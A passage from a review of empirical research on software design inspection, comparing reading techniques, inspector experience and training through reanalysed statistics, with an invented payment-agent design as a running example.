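*Investigating Defect Detection in Object-Oriented Design and Cost-Effectiveness of Software Inspection* (Sabaliauskaite, 2004) compared checklists with perspective-based reading in two experiments at Osaka University. The students read UML designs for a seminar system and a hospital system. In the first experiment, 59 students looked for 15 planted flaws, using either a checklist of 20 questions or the perspective of a user, designer or implementer. On average, students found 70% of the flaws with the checklist and 69% with a perspective.

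These two figures are not really comparable because the perspective readers read only the diagrams that mattered to their role, and Sabaliauskaite scored them only on the six to nine flaws in those diagrams. The average checklist reader found between 10 and 11 flaws, and the average perspective reader found about five. The perspective readers finished in 51 minutes, compared with 63 for the checklist readers, but spent more time per flaw found.

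Perspectives are supposed to add up across a team, so the second experiment is a better test. Fifty-four students read for up to an hour each and then met in teams of three. Sabaliauskaite pooled the lists that the members had made before meeting and found that the checklist teams had the higher recall:

| Experiment | Who was scored | Checklist | Perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laitenberger and colleagues, UML designs | Teams of three practitioners | 43% | 58% |
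| Sabaliauskaite, first experiment | Individual students, with perspective readers scored on their own part | 70% | 69% |
| Sabaliauskaite, second experiment, seminar system | Teams of three students | 71% | 62% |
| Sabaliauskaite, second experiment, hospital system | Teams of three students | 77% | 64% |

A t-test on the published averages gives p-values of about 0.16 for the seminar system and 0.03 for the hospital system. With only nine teams per system, this is modest evidence that the checklists did better. The advantage disappeared in the meetings, where the checklist teams dropped more of their correct findings, and Sabaliauskaite concluded that the two techniques were equally effective for teams.

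### Pooling the experiments

In *Analysis of Inspection Technique Performance*, Dieste, Fernández and colleagues tried to settle such disagreements by combining results. They found 48 experiments, 45 on students and only three on professionals. Many reports left out basic statistics, and eight did not even give average scores. They combined 35 experiments, but split them into small groups by technique, document type, and whether inspectors worked alone or in teams.

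For each experiment, they divided the average score with one technique by the average score with the other. They then took a weighted average of the logarithms of these ratios and converted it back into a ratio:

pooled ratio = exp(Σ wᵢ ln rᵢ / Σ wᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the ratio in experiment i and wᵢ is its weight. Experiments with more participants or less variation count for more. A ratio of 1 means that the two techniques did equally well. For design documents, the results were:

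| Comparison | Measure | Ratio | 95% interval | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist ÷ perspective | Individual recall | 1.047 | 0.991 to 1.106 | 3 |
| Checklist ÷ perspective, with one more experiment | Individual recall | 0.977 | Misprinted | 4 |
| Checklist ÷ usage | Individual recall | 0.663 | 0.515 to 0.853 | 3 |
| Checklist ÷ usage | Individual productivity | 0.753 | 0.548 to 1.036 | 3 |
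| Perspective ÷ ad hoc | Individual recall | 1.141 | 0.657 to 1.983 | 4 |
| Perspective ÷ ad hoc | Team recall | 1.015 | 0.638 to 1.613 | 6 |

Individual reviewers found about the same number of flaws with checklists as with perspective-based reading. The printed interval of 0.991 to 1.106 must be wrong because it excludes the estimate of 0.977. It is identical to the interval in the row above, so someone probably copied it by mistake.

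Usage-based reading is the only technique with a clear advantage. Usage readers found 51% more flaws than checklist readers, with an interval of 17% to 94%. Dieste and colleagues understate this result when they describe usage-based reading as 35% better. Their ratio of 0.663 means that checklist readers found about a third fewer flaws than usage readers, so usage readers found 1/0.663, or 1.51, times as many. If checklist readers had a recall of 30%, for example, we would expect about 45% from usage readers. Usage readers also found about a third more flaws per hour, though chance could explain that difference.

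The advantage is large, and inspectors of a deployment could try the technique with little effort. But the evidence comes from only three experiments, and these may not be very independent, since Dieste and colleagues note that many of the experiments they collected repeated earlier ones. They also had no usable team results for usage-based reading. If three inspectors follow the same ranked list, they may well find the same flaws, so the advantage for a team could be smaller.

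Dieste and colleagues found no significant evidence that inspectors using any of these techniques do better than inspectors who read ad hoc, using their own judgement. But the intervals are too wide to show that the techniques are useless. Perspective teams might find 36% fewer flaws than ad hoc teams, or 61% more. Dieste and colleagues also warn that the method they used for incompletely reported experiments often misses real differences. Checklists also showed no clear advantage over ad hoc reading. For teams reading requirements documents, the ratio of checklist to ad hoc recall was 0.942, with an interval from 0.581 to 1.526.

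Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, pooled experiments on teams and found no clear benefit from the technique. On requirements documents, teams using it did better than teams reading ad hoc but worse than teams using checklists. Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias in the experiments.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing individuals in some studies and teams in others. Suppose that each checklist reader has a 30% chance of noticing any given flaw. If three readers work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

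1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

Now suppose that each perspective reader has a 70% chance of noticing a flaw in her own third of the problems and a 10% chance elsewhere. Her average is also 30%, so an experiment on individuals would find no difference between the techniques. But for a team of three, the chance becomes

1 − 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 76%

Dieste and colleagues found that individuals inspecting designs did equally well with perspectives and checklists, but they had no team results for this comparison. Their finding is therefore compatible with Laitenberger and colleagues' finding that teams did better with perspectives.

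The Osaka teams' results are harder to dismiss. Members using perspectives duplicated less of each other's work, as the theory predicts. On average, two or three flaws per team were found by more than one member, compared with about six for the checklist teams. But each perspective reader found too few flaws for the team to outperform the checklist teams. The one-hour limit may have contributed. Sabaliauskaite notes that some students could not finish in time, whereas the practitioners in the earlier UML experiment had as long as they needed. Perspective readers have tasks to complete as well as questions to answer, so a short limit may hurt them more.

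The type of document could also matter. The Bosch developers inspected code, while Ciolkowski's finding that checklists work better than perspective-based reading concerns requirements. Reading from a tester's perspective might work better on code than on a vague list of requirements, because with code the reader can work out exactly what each test should produce.

Researchers can bias an experiment without being dishonest. If they believe in a technique, they will probably write better instructions for it and explain it with more enthusiasm. "Checklist" and "perspective" are also broad labels, and each team of researchers wrote its own materials, so an experiment compares one particular checklist with one particular set of perspectives. The quality of the questions may well matter more than which technique they belong to.

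### Tailored questions and false reports

Experiments by Villamizar and colleagues suggest that better questions can both raise recall and reduce false reports. They tested a tailored checklist on 56 computer science students in three trials. The students read two user stories (one-sentence descriptions of what a user wants to do) and the security requirements for each. The researchers had planted 14 flaws in the requirements.

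The tailoring relied on keywords. If a user wants to export her personal data, for instance, the word "export" suggests a risk to confidentiality. A program picked out such words and looked up the matching requirements in a list based on guidance from OWASP, an online community for web security. The inspector got a form with only those requirements and four questions about missing, ambiguous, contradictory or wrong requirements.

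In the third trial, 11 students used the security perspectives from 2002 together with the full OWASP list, and 12 used the tailored form. The researchers discarded the results of one student in the tailored group, who had found only one flaw. Average recall was 58% with the tailored form and 38% with the perspectives. The tailored group made an average of 1.7 false reports each, against 5.4 for the perspective group. From the number of flaws each student found, we can estimate the precision of the two groups:

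tailored form: 8.2 / (8.2 + 1.7) ≈ 83%

perspectives: 5.4 / (5.4 + 5.4) = 50%

In the first trial, readers with the tailored form had a reported recall of 54%, against 23% for the other group, but the individual results put the tailored group's recall at about 40%. The second trial, with only eight graduate students, also favoured the tailored form. Its readers averaged 4.5 false reports, against 6.0 for readers who had just the OWASP list.

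The test suited the tailored form, which the researchers had invented. Four of the 14 planted flaws were missing requirements, and the form listed the requirements that should be there. In the third trial, students with the form found 75% of the missing requirements, while the perspective group found 32%. For the other ten flaws, the gap was smaller, at 52% to 41%. Still, missing items are a real problem for anyone reading a design, because there is nothing on the page to notice. The unlogged emails at the invented company are an example, and a form that listed every action the gateway should log would make them much easier to find.

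All of these readers were novices, and experienced inspectors may gain less from such detailed guidance.

Perspectives also seem to have reduced false reports at Osaka, though the difference is smaller when measured as a share of all reports. Before the teams met, the checklist teams' combined lists contained an average of 14 false reports for the seminar system and 12 for the hospital system, compared with 9 and 8 for the perspective teams. But the perspective readers had read fewer diagrams and also reported fewer real flaws. For the seminar system, 47% of the perspective teams' reports were real flaws, compared with 39% of the checklist teams'. For the hospital system, the figures were 52% and 48%.

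## Do experience and knowledge of the system make a better inspector?

Experience seems to help, but years in the job are a poor measure of it. Practice at a closely related task, such as writing the kind of document under inspection, looks like a better measure. Hardly anyone has tested whether inspectors do better when they already know the system they are inspecting. Most of the evidence comes from requirements documents or program code, and the studies that used designs were very small or relied on students with little experience.

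### Four kinds of expert

"Expert" can mean at least four things. Suppose the company with the payment agent asks these people to inspect its design:

- a programmer with twenty years in the job, none of them spent on payments;
- a consultant who is skilled at inspecting and has read fifty designs for flaws;
- an accountant who knows the application domain (the business that the software serves), including how people cheat on supplier payments;
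- the engineer who designed the tool gateway and so knows this particular system.

The accountant, the consultant and the engineer would probably notice different things. The accountant would want to know who had ordered each payment, which would lead her to the shared key. The consultant may have seen other safeguards that fail open. The engineer already knows about the one-minute rule, but he may have added it himself.

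These qualities overlap, which makes them hard to measure separately. Carver (2003), in *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections*, tried to separate some of them. He started from the observation that inspectors' results vary widely even when they all use the same reading technique. He used data from earlier experiments at NASA, at universities and in Brazil to examine more than twenty characteristics, from experience of writing requirements to whether English was the inspector's native language.

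This was a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, but not a strong test of them. Most of the data came from students, and other researchers had designed the experiments to answer different questions. With so many characteristics, a few will appear to matter by chance. Carver's review of the literature also counts researchers' opinions as evidence. For example, Shell chose inspectors from among its geophysicists, testers, users and software developers, and Carver took this as a sign that domain knowledge matters, but it only shows that people at Shell thought so.

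### Years in the job

*The Impact of Educational Background on the Effectiveness of Requirements Inspections* (Carver, Nagappan and Page, 2008) reports an experiment at Microsoft in which more than 70 professionals performed a requirements inspection. Neither a higher degree nor industrial experience significantly affected how many defects a person found. Writing requirements was the only kind of experience that did. People with degrees in subjects unrelated to computer science found significantly more defects than computer science graduates.

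The result on industrial experience does not mean that experience has no effect. We can estimate how large a correlation has to be before an experiment with 70 people has an 80% chance of detecting it:

r ≈ tanh((1.96 + 0.84) / √(70 − 3)) ≈ 0.33

A correlation of 0.33 would mean that experience accounted for about 11% of the variation between inspectors (0.33²). The experiment could easily have missed a smaller correlation. It is therefore decent evidence that years in industry are not the main reason some inspectors find more flaws than others, but it is not evidence against a modest benefit.

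Albayrak and Carver (2014), in *Investigation of individual factors impacting the effectiveness of requirements inspections*, repeated the experiment with 69 professional developers at three companies in Turkey. Inspectors with degrees related to software engineering again did worse than the others, but this time experience made a difference, as did the company and the inspector's English. The effect of English is plausible, since inspection is mostly reading and the developers were presumably reading in a second language. The conflicting results on experience are harder to reconcile. If the companies hired people with different amounts of experience, for instance, it would be difficult to separate the effect of experience from that of the employer.

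The finding about degrees has appeared twice, so it is probably not due to chance, but the reason for it is unclear. Requirements describe what users need, and a programmer may fill a gap in them without noticing, because she can already imagine how the program would work. Another possible explanation is selection, since a software company may hire someone without a computing degree only if that person is unusually good at something else. In either case, it would be rash to expect the same result for architecture diagrams, which take some technical knowledge to read.

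With program code, professionals did clearly better than students. McMeekin, von Konsky and colleagues (2009), in *The Significance of Participant Experience when Evaluating Software Inspection Techniques*, gave about 200 lines of Java with 14 planted defects to 26 professionals and 36 students. Most of the professionals had more than four years in the industry, and nobody in either group had seen the system before. Each person used one of three reading techniques, which made no significant difference. Averaged over all three, the results were:

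| Group | Defects found | Recall | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 professionals | 5.0 | 36% | 0.5 | 91% |
| 36 students | 2.9 | 20% | 1.3 | 69% |

These precision figures are shares of each group's combined reports. One professional made 8 of the group's 13 or so false reports, and without that person the professionals' precision would have been higher still. More than 60% of the professionals also pointed out that the code and diagrams had no documentation, and considered this an important defect. Only 17% of the students mentioned it, and none called it a defect.

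This experiment compares people who have a job in software with people who don't yet, so it doesn't show whether people with fifteen years of experience inspect better than people with five. The gap may also be specific to code. McMeekin and colleagues list an earlier experiment on requirements in which students and professionals had similar results. Professional developers read code every day, but many of them rarely write requirements. If performance depends on practice with the type of document, that would explain both results, as well as the advantage of requirements writers at Microsoft. It would also mean that a panel reading architecture diagrams should include people who have drawn some, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

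A larger study, *Do Individuals' Experience and Task Training Really Affect Software Review Performance?* (Wong and Wilson, 2003), did use a design document. It asked 192 undergraduates in Sydney to spend an hour looking for defects in the design. More than half had worked in the software industry. The correlation between industry experience and the number of real defects found was 0.05, which is practically no relationship. Wong and Wilson mark this figure as statistically significant and conclude that industry experience helps, but with 192 people a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significant. Since the students' industry experience averaged only 11 months, the study is weak evidence about reviewers with many years of experience.

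### Skill at inspecting

Experience of reviewing software was a slightly better predictor in the same experiment. About a quarter of the students had some, and its correlation with the number of real defects found was 0.18, which would explain only about 3% of the variation between students. Students with more review experience also handed in fewer reports that were too vague to judge, and this correlation was somewhat stronger (−0.26). Clear reporting is useful because many reports in the STRIDE experiments counted as wrong because they were vague. The students had an average of three months' experience, so practised inspectors could have a larger advantage.

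Carver describes a case from Oracle in Brazil, where five developers used a set of reading techniques to inspect the design of a tax system. The developer who knew the techniques best reported 57 defects, and the one who knew them least reported 12. But there were only five developers, and the one who reported 57 may have been better at the job or readier to report things. Carver notes that the result was not statistically significant.

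Carver also cites records of more than 6,000 inspection meetings at the computer company Bull. In the second and third years, the number of defects found grew faster than either the number of meetings or the amount of material inspected. He reads this as a sign that the inspectors were getting better with experience, but the later products could also have contained more defects.

Skilled inspectors may also need different instructions. In the data he reanalysed, Carver saw some indications that less experienced inspectors found more defects with detailed instructions, while too much detail reduced the number that experienced inspectors found. This is possibly because a novice may not know where to begin, while an experienced inspector can follow a hunch. Consistent with this, in one of the studies Carver reviewed, among people who inspected requirements without a set technique, those with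 more computing experience found significantly more design-related defects.

A direct test did not confirm that detailed instructions hold back experienced inspectors. In *Investigating the Interaction Between Inspection Process Specificity and Software Development Experience*, Carver, Van Voorhis and Basili (2003) wrote a detailed and a less detailed version of perspective-based reading, and had people with different levels of experience use them to inspect requirements. They found very little difference among the groups. When they re-examined their assumptions about the experiment, they found problems that affected how reliable the results were, so the test doesn't refute the idea either. It remains a plausible guess, but an organisation probably shouldn't take checklists away from its senior people because of it.

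### Knowing the domain and knowing the system

A reviewer can know the domain without knowing the particular product, or the reverse, as the accountant and the gateway's engineer show. Few of the studies that Carver reviews distinguish the two kinds of knowledge.

How much either kind of knowledge helps may depend on whether the inspector has something to compare the document with. Researchers at AT&T pointed out that someone inspecting requirements has no earlier document to check them against, so they must know the domain to tell whether a requirement is right. Inspectors can check a design against the requirements, and code against the design.

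The closest evidence to a direct test of familiarity comes from a NASA organisation that had always chosen inspectors who knew the application domain and wanted to find out whether it could also use others. According to Carver, inspectors who knew less about the product brought a fresh perspective, provided they had a reference document. Outsiders can therefore add something to an inspection, but this finding does not show whether they find more or fewer flaws than insiders.

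At the invented company, a reference document would help an outsider find only some flaws. If the requirements include human approval of every payment of €1,000 or more, anyone who compares them with the diagram can see that the one-minute rule breaks them. But the comparison won't reveal that the gateway fails to log emails if the requirements don't mention emails. To notice that, the inspector needs the domain knowledge that a supplier's bank details are worth stealing and are often sent by email.

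Knowing the domain may also help an inspector imagine how a design will behave. In a psychology study that Carver cites, designers who knew the application domain ran through their half-finished designs in their heads and noted problems to come back to, while newcomers to the domain didn't. An inspector who can do the same with the payment agent might well imagine a request for approval that nobody answers. But the people in the study were working on their own designs, which is a different task from finding flaws in someone else's.

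None of these studies tested the extreme case of familiarity, in which authors inspect their own work. Authors can fill in what the documents leave out, which would help, since the inspectors of the home monitoring system often complained of missing information. But they are also the people most likely to think the plan is right. The engineer who added the one-minute rule to keep payments moving would see it on the diagram as a feature. Authors may therefore be better at noticing where a design departs from their intentions than at noticing that the intentions are wrong, but this is a guess. Fagan's teams included both the designer and people who hadn't written the design, so they didn't rely on either alone.

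### Security experts and security novices at two companies

The best evidence from working professionals on security design comes from two companies in the car and truck industry. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma and colleagues observed 15 people at these companies looking for threats to a system their company had chosen. At a large maker of trucks and buses, six of the seven participants described themselves as security experts or trained in security. At a younger company that tests self-driving technology, all eight called themselves security novices at best, although they knew their system very well. Two of the eight were students who only watched.

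At each company, one team used ordinary STRIDE, a "risk-last" method in which analysts find threats first and then rank them by importance. The other team used eSTRIDE, a "risk-first" variant in which analysts decide which of the system's assets matter most and then follow only those assets through the diagram. For the payment agent, they might start with the integrity of payments and skip the supplier emails.

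| Teams | Method | Correct threats | Incorrect threats | Precision | Correct threats per hour | High-priority threats found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck maker (security experts) | Risk-last | 12 | 15 | 44% | 3.0 | 4 |
| Truck maker (security experts) | Risk-first | 13 | 0 | 100% | 2.6 | 8 |
| Self-driving company (novices) | Risk-last | 40 | 12 | 77% | 5.7 | 6 |
| Self-driving company (novices) | Risk-first | 32 | 14 | 70% | 5.6 | 15 |

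The risk-first teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats, but a similar total number of correct threats. This is promising, but each company had only one team per method. Some of the researchers had also invented the risk-first method, and the researchers decided which threats were high-priority, checking the less clear cases with the companies.

The novices found 72 correct threats against the experts' 25, and found them about twice as fast, but the two groups analysed different systems. The truck maker's experts studied a phone app that updates a vehicle's software, and the novices studied a simulator for testing components. The novices also had longer sessions and drew larger diagrams, with an average of 56 elements against 42. They may have had more threats to find. Tuma and colleagues did not count missed threats, so neither group's recall is known.

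The comparison also doesn't test security knowledge against knowledge of the system, because the teams at both companies knew their systems. When Tuma and colleagues first published the truck maker's results, they explained that each team there included a domain expert who knew the design and had worked for the company for about ten years. The truck maker's teams had security knowledge as well. Years in the job were similar, with three people at each company who had more than ten. The truck maker's people were "experts" in the sense that they knew about security, but most had little practice at this kind of inspection, since five of the seven said they had never taken part in a threat analysis session.

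The novices' reports were more accurate than their precision suggests. Of their 26 incorrect reports, 18 were duplicates, in which a team described the same threat twice in slightly different words. Without the duplicates, their combined precision would be 72 / (72 + 8), or 90%. The experts' precision depends just as much on the scoring. All 15 of their incorrect reports came from the risk-last team. In the first publication, Tuma and colleagues put these reports in a separate category for threats with too little information and gave the team's precision as 100%. The later paper counts them as wrong, which lowers the team's precision to 44%.

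Security knowledge made a clearer difference to how teams judged the importance of threats. The risk-last teams had to rank their own threats, and the researchers agreed with 73% of the experts' rankings but only 32% of the novices'. The researchers lowered half of the novices' rankings, typically from high to medium. High-priority threats also made up 48% of the experts' correct threats, compared with 29% of the novices'. The experts spent longer discussing whether an attack was feasible and discarded many threats that the novices might have written down.

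The novices also reported no correct threats in STRIDE's elevation of privilege category, such as a clerk obtaining the approver's rights. The experts' threats were spread more evenly over the six categories. Tuma and colleagues judge the overall effect of security expertise to be small, and suggest that a company short of experts could let its developers search for threats and hire an expert to check the results. The expert could then remove duplicates and correct exaggerated rankings, but might not notice from the developers' list alone that a whole category was missing, so it would be safer to have the expert do some searching too.

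Two later projects on threat analysis do not settle how much experience matters. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* used only students and left professionals with threat analysis experience to future work. Tuma and Mbaka (2022), in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, published a plan for experiments on gender, educational background and nationality, again with students. They expected these groups to produce equivalent results, but expected women to rate their own work lower than men did, regardless of its quality. The plan improves on earlier experiments by giving everyone the same diagram, so that differences between diagrams can't distort the comparison. It leaves out seniority because students have too little of it to compare.

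## How much does training improve an inspector?

Practice seems to help inspectors a lot when they move on to another part of the same system. In an experiment in Vienna, students who had already inspected one part of a system found over 20 percentage points more of the defects in another part than students who were new to the system. In other experiments, students watched a colleague inspect or studied a list of the flaws they had missed. Neither clearly raised the share of flaws they found when the next document described a different system. All of these experiments used students, and only the Vienna students read design documents.

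### Instruction in a technique

Inspection experiments usually begin with some teaching, but everyone who uses a given technique gets the same lesson, so the results don't show how much the lesson helped. The closest thing to a test is a comparison between people who learned a technique and people who read ad hoc. Dieste and colleagues pooled such experiments and found no significant advantage for the techniques, though the uncertainty was wide.

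The lessons are also short, often about an hour. But longer teaching doesn't guarantee high recall, since the students who had seven and a half hours of lectures on STRIDE still missed most of the threats.

Companies can train their staff for longer, but they rarely set up a comparison. *Introducing Software Engineering Methods into Industrial Practice* (Jackson, 1993) describes a pilot project at MPR Teltech, a Canadian telecommunications company. A technical leader and three colleagues learned to write and inspect module interface specifications, which describe what one part of a program does for the other parts. Jackson judged the methods effective from the participants' response and a preliminary look at the data. This suggests that working engineers will accept such training. But the project introduced a new kind of document at the same time as a new way of inspecting it, so we can't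 tell how much the inspection training added.

### Watching another inspector

Carver, Shull and Basili (2003), in *Observational Studies to Accelerate Process Experience in Classroom Studies*, wanted a low-effort way to give students some of the practice that professionals get at work. They put 26 graduate students at the University of Maryland into 13 pairs and had one member of each pair watch the other inspect.

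Everyone learned perspective-based reading from the user's point of view, which involved writing out how people would use the system. They had an hour's lecture with some practice in class, half an hour of training on how to observe, and 45 minutes in which a researcher watched each pair try both roles on a sample document.

The pairs then inspected two requirements documents. One was for a loan arranger, which bundles a financial institution's loans for sale to investors, and had 18 planted defects in 8 pages. The other was for a system that runs a parking garage, and had 32 planted defects in 17 pages. While one student inspected, the partner took notes and checked that the inspector followed the procedure. The partner was not supposed to look for defects, but could add any that the inspector had missed at the end. The students then swapped roles for the other document. Seven pairs started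 with the loan arranger and six with the garage.

Carver and colleagues also matched the students in each pair by experience. In six pairs, both students had written or reviewed requirements in industry, and in the other seven, neither had. The researchers assigned the documents so that students who inspected the garage document were familiar with that kind of system, while those who inspected the loan arranger document were not.

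Eleven of the 13 teams wrote that observing had been useful, and the other two didn't mention it. Yet average recall was almost identical, at 15.8% for students who inspected without observing first and 15.7% for those who had observed. Carver gives the number of people behind each average in his thesis:

| Inspectors | Document | Recall without observing first | Recall after observing |
|---|---|---|---|
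| Less experienced | Parking garage | 23.5% (3 people) | 10.3% (4 people) |
| Less experienced | Loan arranger | 12.5% (4 people) | 31.5% (3 people) |
| More experienced | Parking garage | 9.8% (3 people) | 11.8% (3 people) |
| More experienced | Loan arranger | 18.5% (3 people) | 11.1% (3 people) |
| Everyone | Both | 15.8% (13 people) | 15.7% (13 people) |

The overall result doesn't show that watching is useless, because the groups were small. The p-values in the thesis imply that individual recalls had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 13 is then

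10 × √(2/13) ≈ 3.9 percentage points

and the 95% interval extends about 8 points in either direction. With recall at 16%, a gain of 8 points would mean finding half as many defects again.

Only the less experienced students who read the loan arranger showed a statistically significant improvement. Those who had observed first found between five and six of the 18 defects on average, and those who hadn't found about two. But this comparison involves only seven people. Its p-value is 0.010 in the conference paper and 0.02 in the thesis. Nearly all the other p-values also double between the two, so the paper probably used one-sided tests. The experiment also compared four such subgroups, and if observing had no effect, the chance that at least one of the four would reach 0.02 is

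1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 8%

In the final journal version, *Can observational techniques help novices overcome the software inspection learning curve?* (2006), the same three researchers concluded only that observing appears to help inexperienced inspectors when they read requirements from a domain they know little about. They also proposed new hypotheses for later studies to test.

### What swapping the documents rules out

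The observers went on to a different document, so they couldn't raise their scores by remembering the defects their partners had found. Because of the swap, some students read each document without observing first and others read it after observing, so the researchers could compare recall on the same document. If everyone had started with the loan arranger and finished with the garage, a difference in difficulty could have looked like learning.

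However, the swap could not make the groups equally able. Each student inspected only once, so those who had observed first were different people from those who hadn't. Carver acknowledges that one group may have been better at inspecting.

Perhaps some groups of pairs were better than others and watching made no difference. The averages fit this explanation. Among the less experienced students, the three pairs who started with the garage averaged 23.5% on the first document and 31.5% on the second, while the four pairs who started with the loan arranger averaged 12.5% and then 10.3%. The more experienced pairs show a weaker version of the same pattern, since those who started with the loan arranger had the higher average in each round.

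What the observer watches may also matter. The novices who did well on the loan arranger had watched fairly successful inspections of a familiar kind of system. Carver and colleagues suggest that an observer who already understands parking garages can concentrate on the inspection procedure. They also suggest that novices may need to watch an expert, watch more than one inspection, or do something more active than take notes. These ideas are reasonable, but the experiment can't separate them, because the novices who had watched a familiar system had also watched better inspections and then read a different document from the other novices.

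### Practice on the same system

In *Early Software Product Improvement with Sequential Inspection Sessions*, Winkler, Thurnher and Biffl randomly divided 104 graduate students in Vienna into two equal groups and had every student inspect a taxi management system twice. The students used usage-based reading and had the system's requirements, design documents and fragments of its code.

The researchers had planted 56 important defects in the design and code. The larger, central part of the system had 30, and students had up to five hours to inspect it. The smaller taxi part had 26, and students had up to three hours. One group inspected the central part first and then the taxi part, and the other group did the reverse.

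| Part of the system | Session | Recall | Precision | Correct defects per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 1 | 34.2% | 36.7% | 2.7 |
| Central | 2 | 55.7% | 44.3% | 4.4 |
| Taxi | 1 | 51.0% | 63.1% | 5.3 |
| Taxi | 2 | 74.6% | 58.3% | 7.4 |

Recall on the central part was 21.5 percentage points higher for students who had already inspected the taxi part (95% interval roughly 17 to 26 points). For the taxi part, the difference was 23.6 points (16 to 31). These differences are much too large to be explained by chance in how the students were assigned. The number of correct defects found per hour also rose, by 63% and 40%, so the students were not just spending longer. But precision rose on one part and fell on the other, so practice did not clearly reduce false reports.

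The less qualified and moderately qualified students gained more than the highly qualified ones. Winkler and colleagues suggest that highly qualified inspectors may already have an approach that suits them. This fits the Maryland experiment, where only the less experienced students appeared to gain, though that result was fragile.

Winkler and colleagues also conclude that inspectors did better if they started with the simpler part. The averages don't support this for recall, because the order affected which defects students found but hardly changed the total. Students who started with the taxi part found 13.3 defects there and then 16.7 in the central part, a total of 30.0. Those who started with the central part found 10.3 and then 19.4, a total of 29.7.

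A more serious problem is that the Vienna experiment measured the combined effect of two kinds of learning. By session 2 the students had practised usage-based reading for several hours, but they had also learned how the taxi system worked. Similarly, an inspector who spends a morning on the payment agent's tool gateway and an afternoon on its approval service will probably do better in the afternoon, partly because she has got used to looking for flaws and partly because she now knows that every payment passes through the gateway.

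The results for session 2 are also surprisingly uniform. On the central part, recall had a standard deviation of only 5.5 percentage points. If every student had the same independent chance of noticing each of the 30 defects, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of

√(0.557 × 0.443 / 30) ≈ 9 percentage points

A smaller spread implies that the students mostly found the same defects. Some defects may have been obvious to anyone who knew the system. The two groups also swapped documents between sessions, so students who compared notes would have produced similar lists. This is only a possibility, since the researchers tried to prevent communication during the study.

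### Feedback on missed flaws

Inspectors don't find out what they missed through practice alone. In *Teaching Software Requirements Inspections to Software Engineering Students through Practical Training*, Goswami and Walia (2016) used an exercise they call reflection to show 39 students at North Dakota State University what they had missed.

The students had a 70-minute lesson on inspecting requirements with a checklist and then inspected a version of the loan arranger with 30 planted faults. A researcher told each student which of their reports were right, wrong or too vague. The students then got the full list of faults. For each one, they wrote whether they agreed it was a fault, whether they had seen it, whether they had reported it, and why. After a discussion and a quick recap of the technique, they inspected a version of the parking garage document with 34 faults.

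Recall barely changed. The 13 graduate students found an average of 4.23 faults before the feedback and 4.85 afterwards, and the 26 undergraduates found 4.35 and then 5.04. But the garage document also had more faults to find:

graduates: 4.23 / 30 = 14.1% before, 4.85 / 34 = 14.3% after

undergraduates: 4.35 / 30 = 14.5% before, 5.04 / 34 = 14.8% after

Even the increases in faults found were not statistically significant. From the undergraduates' p-value of 0.16, we estimate a 95% interval from about 0.3 fewer faults to 1.7 more. The feedback could have helped slightly, but a gain as large as the one in Vienna would have been about seven more faults, which is well outside this interval.

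The students did become faster and described the faults they found more clearly, and both changes were statistically significant in both groups. One student took 70 minutes to find two faults before the feedback and 25 minutes to find four afterwards. Clearer descriptions help whoever has to repair the design, and might have made some of the vague reports in the STRIDE experiments usable.

It's unclear how much of this improvement came from the feedback. No group inspected twice without feedback, so the students may have sped up just because they had done the task before. They also all read the documents in the same order, so a difference between the documents could explain part of the change.

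The students continued to make many false reports. Goswami and Walia give two possible reasons. The students knew that their performance in the second inspection would count towards their grade, which may have encouraged them to report as much as they could. They also kept reporting missing design details that don't belong in a requirements document. Feedback on particular mistakes evidently didn't teach all of them to tell design details from requirements.

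### Training in understanding the document

Inspectors might also benefit from learning how to understand a system before they look for flaws in it. *The Role of Comprehension in Object-Oriented Code Inspections* (Dunsmore, 1999) cites an argument that software engineers have poor strategies for understanding the documents they inspect, and that better strategies would improve their performance.

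Dunsmore describes as-needed comprehension, a strategy of reading only the parts that seem relevant to the task. This is efficient, but the reader can miss dependencies between parts. At the company with the payment agent, an inspector checking whether the payment system records each payment can find a key beside every entry in its records. The records can't identify who paid because everyone uses the same key, but she can't discover this without information about the credential store. Training in comprehension could teach her to work through how all the parts interact before she answers individual questions.

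Dunsmore studied program code, and he noted that little empirical evidence showed whether such understanding helps inspectors. Rifkin and Deimel (2000), in *Program Comprehension Techniques Improve Software Inspections*, supported the idea with a case study, which is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because other things in an organisation can change at the same time as the training. Comprehension training seems plausible for architecture diagrams because many of their flaws involve more than one part, but that reasoning is still the main support for it.

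### Whether the gains last and carry over

The experiments in Maryland, Vienna and North Dakota all measured performance only in the next inspection, so they can't show how long any improvement lasts. Knowledge of a particular system presumably becomes less useful as its developers change it, while the habit of following a procedure might last longer if the inspector keeps using that procedure.

There is a little more evidence on whether gains carry over to another system. The large improvement came from the experiment in which students stayed with the same system:

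| Study | What students did beforehand | Next document | Recall without it | Recall after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winkler and colleagues, central part | Inspected the taxi part | Same system | 34% | 56% |
| Winkler and colleagues, taxi part | Inspected the central part | Same system | 51% | 75% |
| Carver and colleagues, everyone | Watched one inspection | Different system | 16% | 16% |
| Goswami and Walia, graduates | Inspected and got feedback | Different system | 14% | 14% |
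| Goswami and Walia, undergraduates | Inspected and got feedback | Different system | 15% | 15% |

Much of the gain in Vienna may have come from knowing the taxi system. If so, the same students might have done little better after moving on to a hospital system. But the studies also differed in their documents, reading techniques and time limits, so this comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would have some students practise on one part of the taxi system and others on an unrelated system, then give both groups the same remaining part of the taxi system to inspect.

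Earlier inspection experience doesn't always help with a new technique either. Carver examined two experiments in Brazil with graduate students and professionals, and in most cases those with more inspection experience did not find more defects. He suggests that detailed instructions may hold experienced inspectors back, or that experience may help only with the style of inspection in which it was gained. Neither experiment recorded what kind of inspections people had done before, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

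### Why confidence is poor evidence of recall

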